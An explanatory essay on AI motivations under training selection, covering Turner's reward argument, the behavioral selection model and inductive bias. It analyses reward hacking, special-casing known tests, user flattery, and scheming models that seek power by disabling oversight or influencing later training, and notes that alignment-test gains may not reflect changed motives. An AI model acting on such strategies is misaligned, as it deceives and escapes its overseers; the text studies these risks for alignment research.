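In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for collecting coins may therefore become more inclined to collect them without ever having thought about reward. Turner claims that such agents will not by default come to value reward itself, though he doesn't rule it out.

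In a selection model, reward determines how quickly a computation grows, but we can't infer from this what the computation represents. Similarly, in evolution, animals that ate sugar left more offspring, and their descendants like sugar, but most of them have no concept of offspring.

The argument is weaker for a model that understands how its training works. Suppose the reward usually goes to correct answers but sometimes to answers that merely look correct. A model that aims for correctness will lose some reward in the second case, so selection would favour a model that aims for the reward, which will do well in both.

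Turner's supporters can reply that training can't reinforce a computation that has no influence on the outputs, just as selection can't increase a type whose frequency is zero. A model would therefore have to start aiming for reward before training could strengthen that tendency. This reply was strong for agents that learned only to play video games, but it is weaker for language models, which have been trained on text about reward functions before reinforcement learning begins. Whether language models aim for reward is an empirical question that neither Turner's argument nor the objection can settle.

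### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in December 2025 to predict the motivations of AI systems. One of them later explained how it works in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The model treats cognitive patterns, the parts of an AI's thinking that can drive its actions, as the population under selection. The hypothesis is that a pattern is more likely to influence the deployed AI if the actions it drove during training caused training to select it.

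The model represents this as a causal graph whose nodes are outcomes that the AI's actions can affect. A simplified version for a programming task is a chain:

special code for the known tests → passed tests → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power

A pattern could be aimed at any point on this chain and still produce the same actions in training. The follow-up lists three prominent kinds of pattern that are equally fit. Fitness-seekers aim for influence in deployment for its own sake, or for something just before it on the chain, such as reward. Schemers aim for something further along and seek influence as a means to it. Kludges are collections of aims from earlier in the chain that happened to work well in training, such as writing special code for the known tests or flattering the user.

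| Motivation | Behaviour in training | Expected behaviour when new opportunities arise |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Exploits flaws in the reward | Finds creative ways of getting reward, which could include manipulating people |
| Scheming | The same | Tries to gain power, for instance by disabling oversight or influencing how later models are trained |
| Kludge | The same | Is unlikely to pursue very unfamiliar strategies competently |

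The follow-up points out that people often see a model exploiting a flawed reward and don't ask which of these motivations lies behind it. The motivation matters a great deal for what the model will do later. The follow-up also compares AI motivations to human ones. People differ in how much they want status, children or new knowledge. Evolution favoured all of these desires in at least some of our ancestors, but they lead to very different lives today.

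The model has an advantage over the Price equation because it concerns which patterns *cause* their own selection, as Sober's distinction requires. Researchers can also use it to rule out some motivations. If exploiting a flaw in the reward was the best strategy throughout training, a pattern that always prevented the network from doing so should have lost influence. But the model does not determine which of several equally fit patterns a network will have. Researchers would also need to identify cognitive patterns without knowing in advance which ones succeed, and the experiments on competing circuits show how hard that is even in small networks.

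The follow-up acknowledges a more serious omission. A capable AI may reflect on its motivations and change them, and this could be the main thing that determines them. The follow-up also predicts that motivations will change during deployment as AI systems share information and learn from one another, much as human culture has changed what people want. It still describes the model as quite predictive in the short to medium term. That is plausible while training influences an AI more than its own deliberation does, but the follow-up does not test it.

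### Inductive bias

When several networks are equally fit, selection can't explain why training produces one and not another. Many researchers attribute the difference to inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In the maze example, the network follows the door because the door signal is twice as strong, even though following the exit would have worked equally well.

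Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested a strong version of this view in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021). They estimated how often stochastic gradient descent arrived at each of many functions that fit the training data, and compared this with the probability that a network with random weights would compute the same function, given that it fit those data. The two were closely correlated, and both favoured simple functions with low error on new data. They concluded that networks generalize well mainly because simple functions occupy more of the space of possible weights, not because of anything special about gradient descent.

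In selection terms, the starting population contains far more networks of some kinds than of others, and those that fit the data keep their original proportions relative to one another, like the exit-followers and door-followers above.

The experiments used fairly small networks that classified images and other simple data, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to the motivations of a large language model. Other evidence shows that the training path matters. When Singh and colleagues first trained a network on one strategy for long enough, a rival strategy never appeared, although the later data allowed both. Defenders of inductive bias can count the effects of the training path as part of the bias. But if the bias includes everything apart from fitness, the term only labels what selection doesn't explain.

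Explanations that appeal to inductive bias can therefore be misused in the same way as explanations that appeal to fitness. A researcher who decides that following the door was the simpler solution only after seeing the network do it has explained nothing. The maze example avoids this problem because we can calculate the outcome beforehand from the strength of the signals. Nobody has a comparable way to measure which goals, such as honesty or scheming, are simpler for a network to learn.

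### Questions about a claim that a network was selected to want something

Suppose somebody says that a network was selected to want green doors. Before accepting this, we should ask:

1. Did the network's behaviour towards green doors cause it to do well, or did it just accompany something that did? It would help to know what happens when engineers change the doors in training and leave everything else alone.
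2. Which other goals or habits would have produced the same behaviour in training? The exit is an obvious alternative, but so is a tendency to turn towards anything bright.
3. How often did the training data separate these alternatives, and did training continue for long enough afterwards to make a difference?
4. Has anyone tested the network in a situation where the alternatives predict different actions? *From personas to intentions* warns that training can improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its motivations, so a test that resembles the training data may not be informative.
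5. Does something in the network encode the location of the door, and does changing it send the network somewhere else?
6. If other goals were equally fit, what favoured this one? The explanation should rest on something that researchers could have measured before they knew the outcome, such as the brightness of the door.
7. Could the network's aims have changed since that training, through further training or through its own reasoning?
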